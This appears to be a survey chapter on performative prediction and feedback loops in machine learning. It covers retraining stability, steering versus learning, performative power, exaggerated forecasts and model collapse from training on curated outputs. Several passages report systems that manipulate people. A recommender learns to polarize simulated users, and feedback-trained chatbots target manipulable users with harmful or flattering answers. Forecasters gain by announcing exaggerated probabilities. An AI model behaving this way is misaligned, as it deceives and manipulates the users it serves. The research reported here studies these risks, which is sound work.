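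Waiting for the population to settle before retraining doesn't prevent this in the example, because if the developer keeps the model θ in place, the outcome eventually settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), which with ε = 0.6 moves by 1.5 for each unit of change in θ. Waiting can still help when groups hear about a new model at different times. Brown and colleagues find that a developer who lets the slow groups catch up needs about as many rounds of deployment but fewer rounds of retraining.

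Several developers can also learn from the same population. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under mild assumptions, developers who all keep retraining reach a stable equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own model, even counting that model's effect on the data, can be found efficiently only in a restricted class of games. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that all predict the same outcome. It proves that small updates can lead to a stable and optimal result, while large updates can lead to instability and even mathematical chaos.

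Influence that looks harmless when one developer retrains may not be harmless when a whole market does. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in any one forecaster's prediction. If one forecaster retrains alone, the predictions will converge. If five retrain together on the same data, their combined feedback is 1.5 and the predictions diverge. Smaller updates wouldn't prevent this, because each one would still move the predictions away from equilibrium. But if each forecaster's effect were −0.3, the predictions would overshoot equilibrium, and moving only halfway to the retrained model each round would make them converge.

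### Learning from a sample

The theorem assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution. When the developer has only a sample, Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining gets close to the stable model and stays there if ε is below γ/(2β), but the number of examples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features. Updating the model a little after every example avoids this requirement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review includes a result that such updates converge whenever ε is below the original threshold of γ/β. When people respond strongly, making many updates before deploying the next model works better.

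Rodemann and colleagues ask how well a model trained on people who have already reacted to earlier versions will work for everyone else. Their bound on the extra error grows with the share of the sample that has changed, so a developer can safely conclude less from its sample as it changes more of the people in it. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds if ε(1 + L) is above 1, where L is how far the retrained model moves per unit of movement in the data. The proof above shows that L is at most β/γ. If L equals β/γ, Brown and colleagues' guarantee of convergence stops holding at the same threshold, ε(1 + L) = 1.

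They illustrate the bound with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). If those changes were reactions to a model's predictions, the model's loss on the wider population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30, of which 0.29 comes from the 3% who changed. A model that predicts a 50% chance of staying unemployed for everyone has a loss of 0.69. The records contain no actual predictions, so the example doesn't measure feedback, but it does show how quickly a worst-case guarantee weakens.

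Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the initial model, trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee, which is in tension with retraining to stability. They suggest keeping that model and using the later data to estimate how people respond.

### Which signals survive retraining

All of these results treat the model's influence as something to keep small. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what happens when it is large. In the basic setting, the average outcome for an item x is a·s(x) + b·h(x), where s(x) is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, h(x) is the deployed prediction, and a and b are the strengths of the signal and the feedback. For a video platform, the outcome could be watch time and the stable signal could be video quality.

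Each round of retraining with the squared error replaces the prediction h with a·s + b·h. If b is between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to a·s/(1 − b), whatever the first model was. The stable model therefore keeps the signal's ranking but changes the scale. The coin is the case where a = μ and b = ε.

If b is 1 or more, plain retraining doesn't converge, but Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can fix this. With a penalty of weight λ, each round's prediction is (as + bh)/(1 + λ), and the predictions converge if and only if the size of b is less than 1 + λ. Suppose a is 1 and b is 9, so that feedback is nine times as strong as quality. With λ = 18, the predictions converge to 0.1 times quality, while actual watch time is 1.9 times quality. The predictions are too low by a factor of 19, but they rank the videos correctly. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after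 each round also recovers the ranking for any positive b, although strong feedback makes this slow.

This is encouraging for a platform that only needs a ranking, but it depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also treats the case where feedback varies, and the limit is then as(x)/(1 − b(x)). Suppose a = 1 and there are two videos. The first has quality s = 1 and feedback b = 0.8, perhaps because its thumbnail makes people click on whatever the platform promotes. The second has s = 2 and b = 0.2. The predictions settle at 5 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the worse video ranks higher. The stable signal could also be something less desirable than quality, such as a prejudice that people hold regardless of the model, and it would survive retraining in the same way.

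In the basic setting, a developer doesn't have to wait for convergence. The first three slopes in the coin table are 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139. The slope rises by 0.03 and then by 0.009, which is 0.3 times as much, so ε = 0.3 and μ = 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.1. The bank can then calculate both the stable slope and the optimal one. This requires the response to be linear and constant over time.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of human text and their own output. If 10% of each round's data comes from a fixed source outside the loop, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round. If the developer keeps all past data and adds new data in the same proportions, halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Both results assume unlimited data and a model that fits that data perfectly, so they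 don't account for rare phrases that a finite sample can miss.

### When the first model decides the outcome

Below the threshold, the starting point affects only how long convergence takes. Above it, there can be several stable models. Suppose a bandwagon effect is weak when an election looks one-sided and strong when it looks close, with R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. The result then equals the forecast at 0%, 50% and 100%. Near 50%, an extra point in the forecast adds about one and a half points to the result, so small deviations from 50% grow. A pollster who starts at 51% and always republishes the latest result reaches 99.9% after twelve rounds, while one who starts at 49% with the same voters reaches 0.1%. Both pollsters end up with an accurate forecast.

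The time between retraining rounds can matter as much as the first model. In the homework example, a developer who starts with the "no" chatbot and retrains after a year finds 54 believers out of 100 and switches the answer to "yes". But suppose people keep their changed opinions and the chatbot persuades one in ten of the remaining believers that the answer is "no" in the second year. A developer who waits two years finds about 49 believers, so retraining keeps the answer at "no" and the number of believers keeps falling. Brown and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because the chatbot can give only two answers and a small change in opinion near 50% flips which one retraining selects.

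## Can a model lower its error by making people more predictable?

In the coin example, the optimal model has a lower loss than the stable one even though its probabilities are wrong, because its exaggerated predictions make applicants' outcomes less uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it steering when a developer lowers the loss by changing the population in this way. They contrast it with learning, which means fitting a model to the population as it is.

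### Separating learning from steering

Suppose a developer has deployed model φ and is thinking of replacing it with θ. The performative risk of the new model splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, which learning lowers. The bracketed term is the change in that loss once people respond to the new model. If this change is negative, the response has made people easier for this model to predict. The equation is trivially true, because DPR(φ, θ) cancels out, but it separates improvement due to learning from improvement due to people's response.

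If a bank moves from the stable slope of 0.143 to the optimal slope of 0.25, its loss on today's data rises from 0.2296 to 0.2411. The applicants' response then lowers the loss by 0.0161, to 0.2250, so all of the improvement over the stable slope comes from steering.

A developer can also steer by accident. When the homework chatbot persuaded four people, its loss fell by four percentage points, a steering gain that nobody planned. In influence-aware optimization, by contrast, the developer chooses the model partly for such gains. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* leaves to future research the question of exactly how existing methods reach their stable or optimal results. A low performative risk in an experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from steering.

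### How far can a firm move people?

The possible gain from steering depends on how much influence the firm has. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures this influence using the distance between each person's current data and the data the same person would produce after the firm took an action, such as deploying a particular model. The firm's performative power, P, is the largest distance, averaged over everyone, that any available action could cause.

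In the homework example, before there is any chatbot, deploying "yes" would change 4 minds out of 100 and deploying "no" would change 6. If each changed mind counts as a distance of one, P is 0.06. P measures what the firm could do, so a firm can have a lot of power without using it. P also counts each person's change separately. If a model turned ten believers into doubters and ten doubters into believers, the overall split and D(θ) would stay the same, but the firm's power would be at least 0.2.

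An investigator has to choose whose data to consider, which actions to include and how to measure distance. For a video platform, the investigator could measure the change in hours viewers spend watching radical content, or how much creators alter their videos to suit the ranking algorithm. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's goals or define its market. Later studies have used the definition to estimate the power of real platforms.

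Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power has little to gain from steering. Every available model leaves the population within P of its current state, so the data from any two models are at most 2P apart. If moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then switching between two models' data changes any model's loss by at most 2LP. A model trained on current data does at least as well on that data as the optimal model. When people respond to each model, the trained model's loss rises by at most 2LP and the optimal model's loss falls by at most 2LP, so the trained model's performative risk is at most 4LP above the optimum.

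The bound can be loose. In the homework example, it allows a gain of 24 percentage points, while the actual gain is zero, because training on the original data already selects "yes". But if P is zero, the firm can do no better than ordinary learning. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. The seller in the earlier pricing example acted like a price-taker even though it could affect demand, and it earned no revenue.

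Competition reduces this power. Suppose several identical banks share the coin example's applicants, each applicant responds to one bank chosen at random, and every bank is scored on all applicants. A single bank would choose the optimal slope, 0.25. If each bank allows for its own influence, the equilibrium slope is 0.182 with two banks and 0.149 with ten, and it approaches the stable value of 0.143 as the number of banks grows. The previous section's five forecasters had the opposite effect because each added its own influence, whereas these banks divide a fixed amount of influence.

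Competition thus makes steering unprofitable, but even the stable model changes the population by widening the gap between the two types. If the banks colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly and choose the optimal slope.

Hardt and colleagues also study people who change their own features to get a favorable decision, as a video creator might shorten videos to rank higher. People will change only as much as the decision is worth to them, so the firm's power depends on how much better its service is than the next best option. Personalization maximizes this power because the firm can demand as much from each person as that person will tolerate, whereas with a single rule for everyone it demands less from some people than they would accept. With two competing firms, power can fall to zero, but this result depends on the assumptions that the services are perfect substitutes and that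 everyone picks whichever firm offers the better deal.

### Why exaggeration pays

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out what steering does to the population and to the forecasts. Their setting is a single yes-or-no event with one public forecast. If the forecast is f and the event then has probability q, the average squared error has the same two parts as for the coin:

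(q − f)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster who can influence an event's probability, q, can accept some error in the forecast, f, in exchange for less uncertainty about the outcome. The error is (q − f)², and the uncertainty is q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

With positive feedback, the outcome in their model is a weighted average of the base rate b, which is how often the event would happen without any influence, and the forecast:

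q = (1 − ε)b + εf

Suppose a drug would cure 70% of patients, and belief in the drug adds a placebo effect of strength ε = 0.3. If the company announces 70%, then 70% of patients recover, so the forecast is accurate and the loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. With naive retraining from this point, the company keeps announcing 70% and the recovery rate never changes.

Now suppose the company announces 71%. The recovery rate rises by 0.3 points, which lowers the uncertainty by about 0.0012. The forecast is now off by 0.7 points, but the squared error is only about 0.00005. A small exaggeration of an accurate forecast therefore always lowers the total error here, and the company minimizes that total by exaggerating until going further would add more error than it removes.

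We can find that point by measuring f and b from 50%, with x = f − ½ and s = b − ½. The loss becomes ¼ − 2(1 − ε)sx + (1 − 2ε)x², which is the coin's performative risk with (1 − ε)s in place of μ. This loss is lowest at x = (1 − ε)s/(1 − 2ε). With s = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, this gives x = 0.35, so the company announces 85%. The recovery rate becomes 74.5% and the loss falls from 0.210 to 0.201.

More patients recover, but the announcement overstates the drug's effect by more than ten points. Tsoy and colleagues point out that such exaggeration could make it harder to identify the best drug. An honestly advertised rival that cures 75% of patients would look ten points worse than this drug, despite working slightly better.

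Stronger feedback makes the forecast that minimizes squared error more extreme. With a base rate of 70%, the best forecast reaches 100% once ε is 0.375. If ε is 0.5 or more, the best forecast is 0% or 100% for any base rate except exactly 50%. With ε = 0.6, the best forecast for a base rate of 51% is 100%, which raises the actual rate to 80.4%. For a base rate of 49%, the best forecast is 0%, which lowers the actual rate to 19.6%. A 2-point difference between two populations therefore grows to about 61 points.

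The incentive is stronger when outcomes depend partly on earlier ones, because a shift now also makes later rounds easier to predict. In the drug example with ε = 0.3, suppose the underlying rate each round is halfway between the last round's rate and the original 70%. By Tsoy and colleagues' formulas, a forecaster who weights each round's loss at 90% of the one before should eventually announce 100%. The actual rate then settles at about 84%, whereas a naive forecaster who starts at 70% stays there.

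These calculations assume that the forecaster knows how people respond. Tsoy and colleagues find that the naive forecast sometimes does better when the forecaster has to estimate the base rate from a small sample. In one simulation, a forecaster learned the response by announcing 0% or 100% at random for the first four rounds, and its later forecasts quickly approached the theoretical optimum. A drug company using this method would have to tell patients something wildly false.

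### When people do the opposite

Negative feedback reverses the comparison. Suppose that, without forecasts, road A is the less busy of two roads 70% of the time. When a traffic service announces that A is likely to be clear, drivers switch to it. Tsoy and colleagues' model with ε = −0.3 then gives the following results, alongside those for the drug:

| Feedback | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Uncertainty | Error term | Loss |
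|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| +0.3 | Influence-aware | 85% | 74.5% | 0.190 | 0.011 | 0.201 |
| −0.3 | Naive, first round | 70% | 58% | 0.244 | 0.014 | 0.258 |
| −0.3 | Naive, after many rounds | 60.8% | 60.8% | 0.238 | 0 | 0.238 |
| −0.3 | Influence-aware | 58.8% | 61.4% | 0.237 | 0.001 | 0.238 |

The naive service moves the outcome by 12 points in the first round, and the influence-aware service moves it by 8.6. The influence-aware service understates the difference between the roads, as the optimal coin model does when feedback is negative. With further retraining, the naive service's outcomes go from 58% to 61.6% and 60.5%, then settle at 60.8%, which reduces its shift from 12 points to 9.2. The two services' losses are then almost equal.

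A larger shift isn't necessarily worse for the drivers. Tsoy and colleagues consider more even use of the two roads desirable, and by that standard the naive service does slightly better. They also show that, with negative feedback, an accurate forecast always changes the outcome. To keep road A's figure at 70%, the service would have to announce 30%.

### Can a learner discover steering on its own?

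Whether a forecaster gains by steering also depends on timing. If the service updates so quickly that each forecast is scored before people react to it, a forecaster that minimizes only the current round's error has no reason to exaggerate. But suppose there are two rounds, the feedback is positive with a strength of 0.3, and error in the second round counts 90% as much as error in the first. The best first forecast for a 70% event is then about 76%, which is less accurate in the first round but makes the event more predictable in the second. Training models to minimize only current error might therefore seem to prevent steering.

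Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An "auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that the algorithm itself causes in the data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it. They worried that a routine change to the training method could reveal the incentive, even if the developer didn't change the loss.

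In the first of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other in the next step. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. The agent is supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it passes by refusing to cooperate.

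Learners trained with ordinary methods almost always passed the test. They often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only for the present, but those whose earlier actions happened to make later steps easier scored well at selection, so the procedure copied them. Failures were most common in large populations with frequent selection.

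Failures also occurred when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead wasn't the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation was also involved. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperating tends to coincide with high rewards even though it lowers the current one. To check, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward from each action, without any selection. With a specially chosen starting state, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but without that starting state it always defected.

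The third experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase them. Accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, and the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps, which made the remaining audience easy to predict.

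Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the learner that made the change. In the two simple tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed.

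In the news recommender, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift. The copies' audiences developed different interests, so each swap gave a learner users whose interests differed from those of its previous users. Swapping also slowed learning when the researchers used it without population-based training. The method assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would be hard to arrange for real users who read and talk to each other. Even where it works, it only removes an incentive to change people. It doesn't prevent accidental changes, and it gives the learner no incentive to preserve people's existing views, whereas a penalty on shift might.

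### Later tests

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) argued that Krueger and colleagues' learners were unlike the reinforcement learning that large platforms had started to use, which optimizes for clicks over a whole sequence of recommendations. In the paper's simulation, a Q-learning recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Simulated users become more likely to click on content from their own side after seeing content from the opposing side.

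The recommender learned to exploit this. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing content to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. This polarized them, so they clicked more often on the left-wing articles that followed. Of the five simulated users, the recommender polarized all but the centrist.

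Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits its influence if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change people's preferences. This definition assumes nothing about intent, and a researcher can check it in a simulation by training the system twice, with and without that influence. The simulation result shows that the algorithm will find a way to improve its performance by polarizing people if one exists. It doesn't show whether one exists for real users, because the simulation assumes that it does and uses a deliberately simplified model of polarization.

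In this case, the developer created the incentive openly by telling the system to value future clicks. Training language models on user feedback creates a related incentive to change the person giving the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful or flattering answers. The results suggest that training may produce a chatbot that targets users who can be manipulated into giving good ratings, even if they are a very small fraction of all users. The chatbot's average behavior across all users could still look fine. The simulated ratings aren't representative of users in general, although the paper describes them as plausible for some minorities of users.

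Developers can also make people more predictable openly. Chatbot training often relies on a mathematical model of how people choose between two answers, and real choices don't always fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes randomized experiments in which researchers tried to change the people instead of the model. In some, they trained participants to judge by a particular rule, and in others they displayed the quantities that the rule depends on. Participants had already learned what counted as success in the task, so the aim was to change how they expressed preferences, not what they wanted. This is still steering in the sense used here, but participants take part knowingly, and it could make their ratings more informative.

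### Accurate forecasts are always possible

A forecaster could choose not to steer people and aim only for forecasts that match the outcomes they cause. Perdomo proved in 2025 that this can always be achieved efficiently, provided that outcomes stay within a fixed range and people's features don't change. Each person's outcome can depend in any way on their features and the forecast they receive, and their response to the forecast can even change abruptly.

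The proof uses algorithms designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the outcome to make it look bad. One such algorithm keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts that resemble the current one. It looks for a forecast at which this weighted total is zero. If the total is positive even for a forecast of 100%, past forecasts in similar cases were too low, so the algorithm predicts 100%. It predicts 0% if the total is negative even for a forecast of 0%. Whatever happens next, the new error can't reinforce the old ones. The accumulated error therefore grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and the average error shrinks toward zero.

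The final forecaster picks one of the algorithm's past prediction rules at random for each new case. Its forecasts are right on average, overall and within every group the developer specified in advance. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo shows that such a forecaster is also stable when compared with a chosen set of alternative models. This partly answers Morgenstern's doubts about economic forecasting, because a forecaster can publish forecasts that are right on average without knowing how people will react to them.

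But accurate forecasts can be useless. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number slightly above it is right on average, and no smooth statistical test can detect much wrong with the forecasts. Their squared error is about ¼, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time, with a squared error of only 0.01. Perdomo calls accurate predictions of this kind "often undesirable" in the abstract, but proves only that such cases exist.

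Forecasting 100% also has an error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is dropping out of school, one of these optimal forecasts keeps almost every student in school and the other leads almost every student to drop out, but both have the same squared error. Perdomo notes that a developer can choose a loss that favors a particular outcome, such as fewer dropouts. The system is then meant to steer people, as a collision warning is. Krueger and colleagues give the collision warning as an example of a desirable shift, because it succeeds when the driver brakes and the predicted crash doesn't happen.

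## Why does retraining on what users pick narrow the model's output?

When models produce text or pictures that later models train on, the output can lose variety even if nobody's views change, because each model learns from an imperfect copy of the earlier data. Variety falls faster when users pick the outputs they like best and developers train on those picks. Over many rounds, even a slight preference for one kind of output can eliminate the others.

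### Training on copies

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 texts that express the same idea, and one of them uses a rare phrase. A model learns exactly how often each phrase occurs and writes 1,000 new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The rare phrase has a 37% chance of appearing in none of the new texts, in which case no later model will use it. Common phrases last longer, but their shares drift by chance until only one phrase is left. A phrase's expected share stays the same from one model to the next, so its chance of being the last one left equals its original share.

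Researchers call this narrowing model collapse. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the dispute about it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that indiscriminate training on model output can cause irreversible defects and make rare cases disappear. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and separately Seddik and colleagues, argued that developers can limit the damage by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it.

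Keeping the old data limits how much error builds up from one model to the next. Suppose each model only has to learn an average from 100 data points with a standard deviation of 1. The first model's estimate is typically off by 0.1. If every later model trains only on 100 points generated by its predecessor, each one adds a new error of that size, and the fiftieth is typically off by about 0.7. If the developer keeps all the data, each new batch is a smaller part of the total and adds less error. The variance of the error is then 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), so the typical error never exceeds 0.13.

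This calculation assumes that each model's output is a fair sample of what it learned. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a tiny language model from scratch on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a program can check, and repeated this for 50 generations. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, every expression was correct by generation 6, but by generation 39 the model produced a single expression over and over. For about ten generations, the expressions became more alike while the number of distinct ones held steady, so a developer who only counted duplicates would have noticed the narrowing late.

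Keeping all the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Over 50 generations, diversity fell by about 36% when the developer added only synthetic data, by 22% when a tenth of each new batch was fresh real data, and by 11% when a quarter was. One likely reason is that Briesch and colleagues generated text at a "temperature" of 0.8, a setting that makes likely words even likelier, so each generation's output was narrower than what the model had learned. Briesch and colleagues expect diversity to reach zero eventually in every case, but they are extrapolating from mostly single runs.

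The two sides of the dispute were largely studying different procedures. Replacing real data with synthetic data leads to collapse, while keeping real data in the mix slows or limits the loss of variety. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining stays close to the best available model if less than a third of the data is synthetic. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extended this result to larger synthetic shares, provided that the best available model fits the real data closely enough. Later theory has examined how model size and the data mixture affect the loss of variety. The open question is how much variety a large model loses under a realistic mixture, which can't be determined from an average of 100 points or a model of logical expressions.

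### Samples and best guesses

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows that the effect of retraining depends heavily on how a model turns what it has learned into output. Suppose two-thirds of the female healthcare workers in a photo dataset are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse and be right 67% of the time. A model that labels a random two-thirds of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor" will be right only 56% of the time. But if people post the labelled photos and the model's labels make up 80% of new data, the more accurate model pushes the share labelled "nurse" toward 93%, while the less accurate one leaves it at two-thirds.

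In Taori and Hashimoto's general setting, people label m new examples each round, the current model labels k, and the developer retrains on all the data collected so far. Suppose the bias of a model's labels never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias then never exceeds the original bias by more than δ(m + k)/m. To see where the formula comes from, let B be the most extra bias the training data can have in the long run. People's labels add none, and the model's labels have at most B + δ, so B = (B + δ)k/(m + k), which gives B = δk/m. The model can add another δ, which brings the total to δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%, compared with δ if people label them all.

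In one study, an image classifier trained on data in which half the pictures were dogs was well calibrated from the start. Its share of "dog" labels rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds of retraining on data that was 80% model-labelled. A model that described people in photos was badly calibrated. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, it labelled 90% of the people female at the start and 97% after 16 rounds. For activities with mostly men, its labels shifted toward men.

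The third test used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. When the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, leaving out the least likely, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula predicted from the first model's error. Overtraining the model until it nearly memorized its data brought the final figure down to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text. The figure fell because overtrained models tend to reproduce the variety in their data.

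### Picking one of K

In all of these experiments, the model's output went into the next dataset without anyone choosing it, but real users choose among outputs. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favorite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. Ferbach and colleagues study what happens when a model trains on such picks. They give each output x a reward r(x), which measures its appeal, and assume that a user who sees K outputs picks each one with probability proportional to e^r(x).

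Suppose a model makes sunsets and portraits in equal numbers and shows each user two pictures to choose from. When a user sees one of each, they pick the sunset 60% of the time. If sunsets are a share p of the model's output, their share of the picks is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p). The next model is trained on those picks and makes sunsets in that proportion, so their share goes from 50% to 55%, then 60%, reaching 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. The arithmetic is the same if 60% of users always prefer sunsets and 40% always prefer portraits, in which case the 40% end up with a model that almost never makes what they want.

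In general, the next model's probability of producing x is p(x)H(x), where p(x) is the current probability and H(x) is K times the chance that a user picks x over K − 1 other random outputs. H(x) is above 1 for outputs that users pick more often than chance and below 1 for the rest. When K is very large, H(x) is e^r(x) divided by its average, so after t rounds the original probability of x has been multiplied by e^(t·r(x)) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. With K this large, sunsets in the example would reach 98% after ten rounds instead of 89%.

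Retraining on what users pick resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, the developer trains the model to increase a reward based on human judgments, with a penalty of weight λ for moving far from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that when K, the number of outputs users choose from, is very large, t rounds of retraining on picks give the same model as RLHF with λ = 1/t. Each round therefore acts like a reduction in the penalty, although the developer never chose one.

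When users' preferences stay fixed, retraining narrows the output because no round favors the less popular options. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r(x), where r(x) measures how appealing users find output x, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average can stop rising only when all the remaining outputs are equally appealing, and by then everything less appealing has disappeared. Outputs that tie for most appealing survive, so if users like all sunsets equally, the model can go on making different sunsets.

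Output can narrow even without a preference for any particular subject. Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs, with an image classifier standing in for the users. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded confident identification of any class, the classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

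### Adding reference data to the picks

The obvious remedy is to mix users' picks with reference data, which comes from a fixed source outside the loop. In the example with sunsets and portraits, suppose the reference data contains equal numbers of each. Sunsets then settle at 55% if half of each round's training data is reference data, and at 79% if only 10% is. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment with the confident classifier, training on two-thirds real data kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

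They also prove a limit on how far the model can move. Picking one output out of K can multiply an output's share by at most K. So if η, the fraction of picks in the training data, is below 1/K, no output's share can ever exceed (1 − η)/(1 − ηK) times its share in the reference data. With four pictures to choose from and 10% picks, that is 1.5 times. The limit holds for any fixed preferences, but it doesn't apply when most of the training data is picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated users who picked maliciously to push the model away from what people want, and found that a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to defend against them.

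### When preferences follow the model

Users' tastes can change with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the model and its users influence each other. They describe each output by a list of features φ(x), scaled to length 1, and users' preferences by a list of weights w, one for each feature. The reward of x is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights, and a number τ sets how sharply users distinguish between rewards. Each round has two updates:

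p_new(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p(x) H(x)

w_new = (1 − ρ) w + ρ × (average features of the new model's output)

The first is Ferbach and colleagues' retraining rule with reference data p_ref. The second moves preferences a fraction ρ of the way toward the model's current output.

Without reference data, every output can be an equilibrium. Suppose the model produces nothing except one picture of a cat. Users can pick only that picture, so the next model produces only that picture. Users' preferences drift until they match its features, and then nothing changes. The same holds for any other picture, even one that users disliked at first.

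If users' preferences stay fixed, their original tastes determine which kind of picture takes over, but if preferences drift toward the model's output, the model's starting output and the speed of the drift matter too. Suppose the model starts with 80% pictures of kind A and 20% of kind B, but users initially give B a reward 0.2 higher. Let K be very large, τ = 1, and each kind have a single feature of its own. With fixed preferences, B overtakes A in the seventh round and eventually takes over. If preferences move halfway toward the model's output each round, users come to prefer A after the first round, and A reaches 99% by the seventh. If they move only 1% of the way each round, B still takes over.

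Wei and colleagues describe this narrowing as the lock-in of whichever output starts with an advantage. With features like those in their experiments, their proof applies only if the output already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces and preferences are already close to the output's features. Their simulations suggest that much smaller leads can be enough to cause lock-in.

With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the model and its users reach it from any starting point. The proof is a contraction argument like the one for ordinary retraining, with a second term added because preferences drift. It requires η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) bounds how strongly a change in the model's output carries over to the next round, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) does the same for a change in preferences.

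The theorem shows that some amount of reference data is enough, but its condition is far too strict to give developers a useful estimate of that amount. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, η would have to be below about one in ten billion. Even if users picked almost at random, with τ close to zero, the condition would require η to be below one-sixth, although any fixed amount of reference data would be enough in that case.

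### What the simulations found

Wei and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10 with a modern image generator. Each round, the model made 10,000 pictures, simulated users kept 5,000, and the model trained further on those, mixed in some runs with real pictures as reference data. Without reference data, when the users started out preferring airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, the ten classes stayed close to equal from both starting points.

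Simple arithmetic explains most of this. With τ = 5, users favor an airplane over any other picture by odds of about 148 to 1, so airplanes should make up nearly all of the picks, compared with 10% of the reference data. With half reference data, airplanes should then be about 55% of the output, and the corresponding run settled at around 50%. With 90% reference data, they should be about 19%, so output described as "close to equal" could still tilt noticeably toward airplanes.

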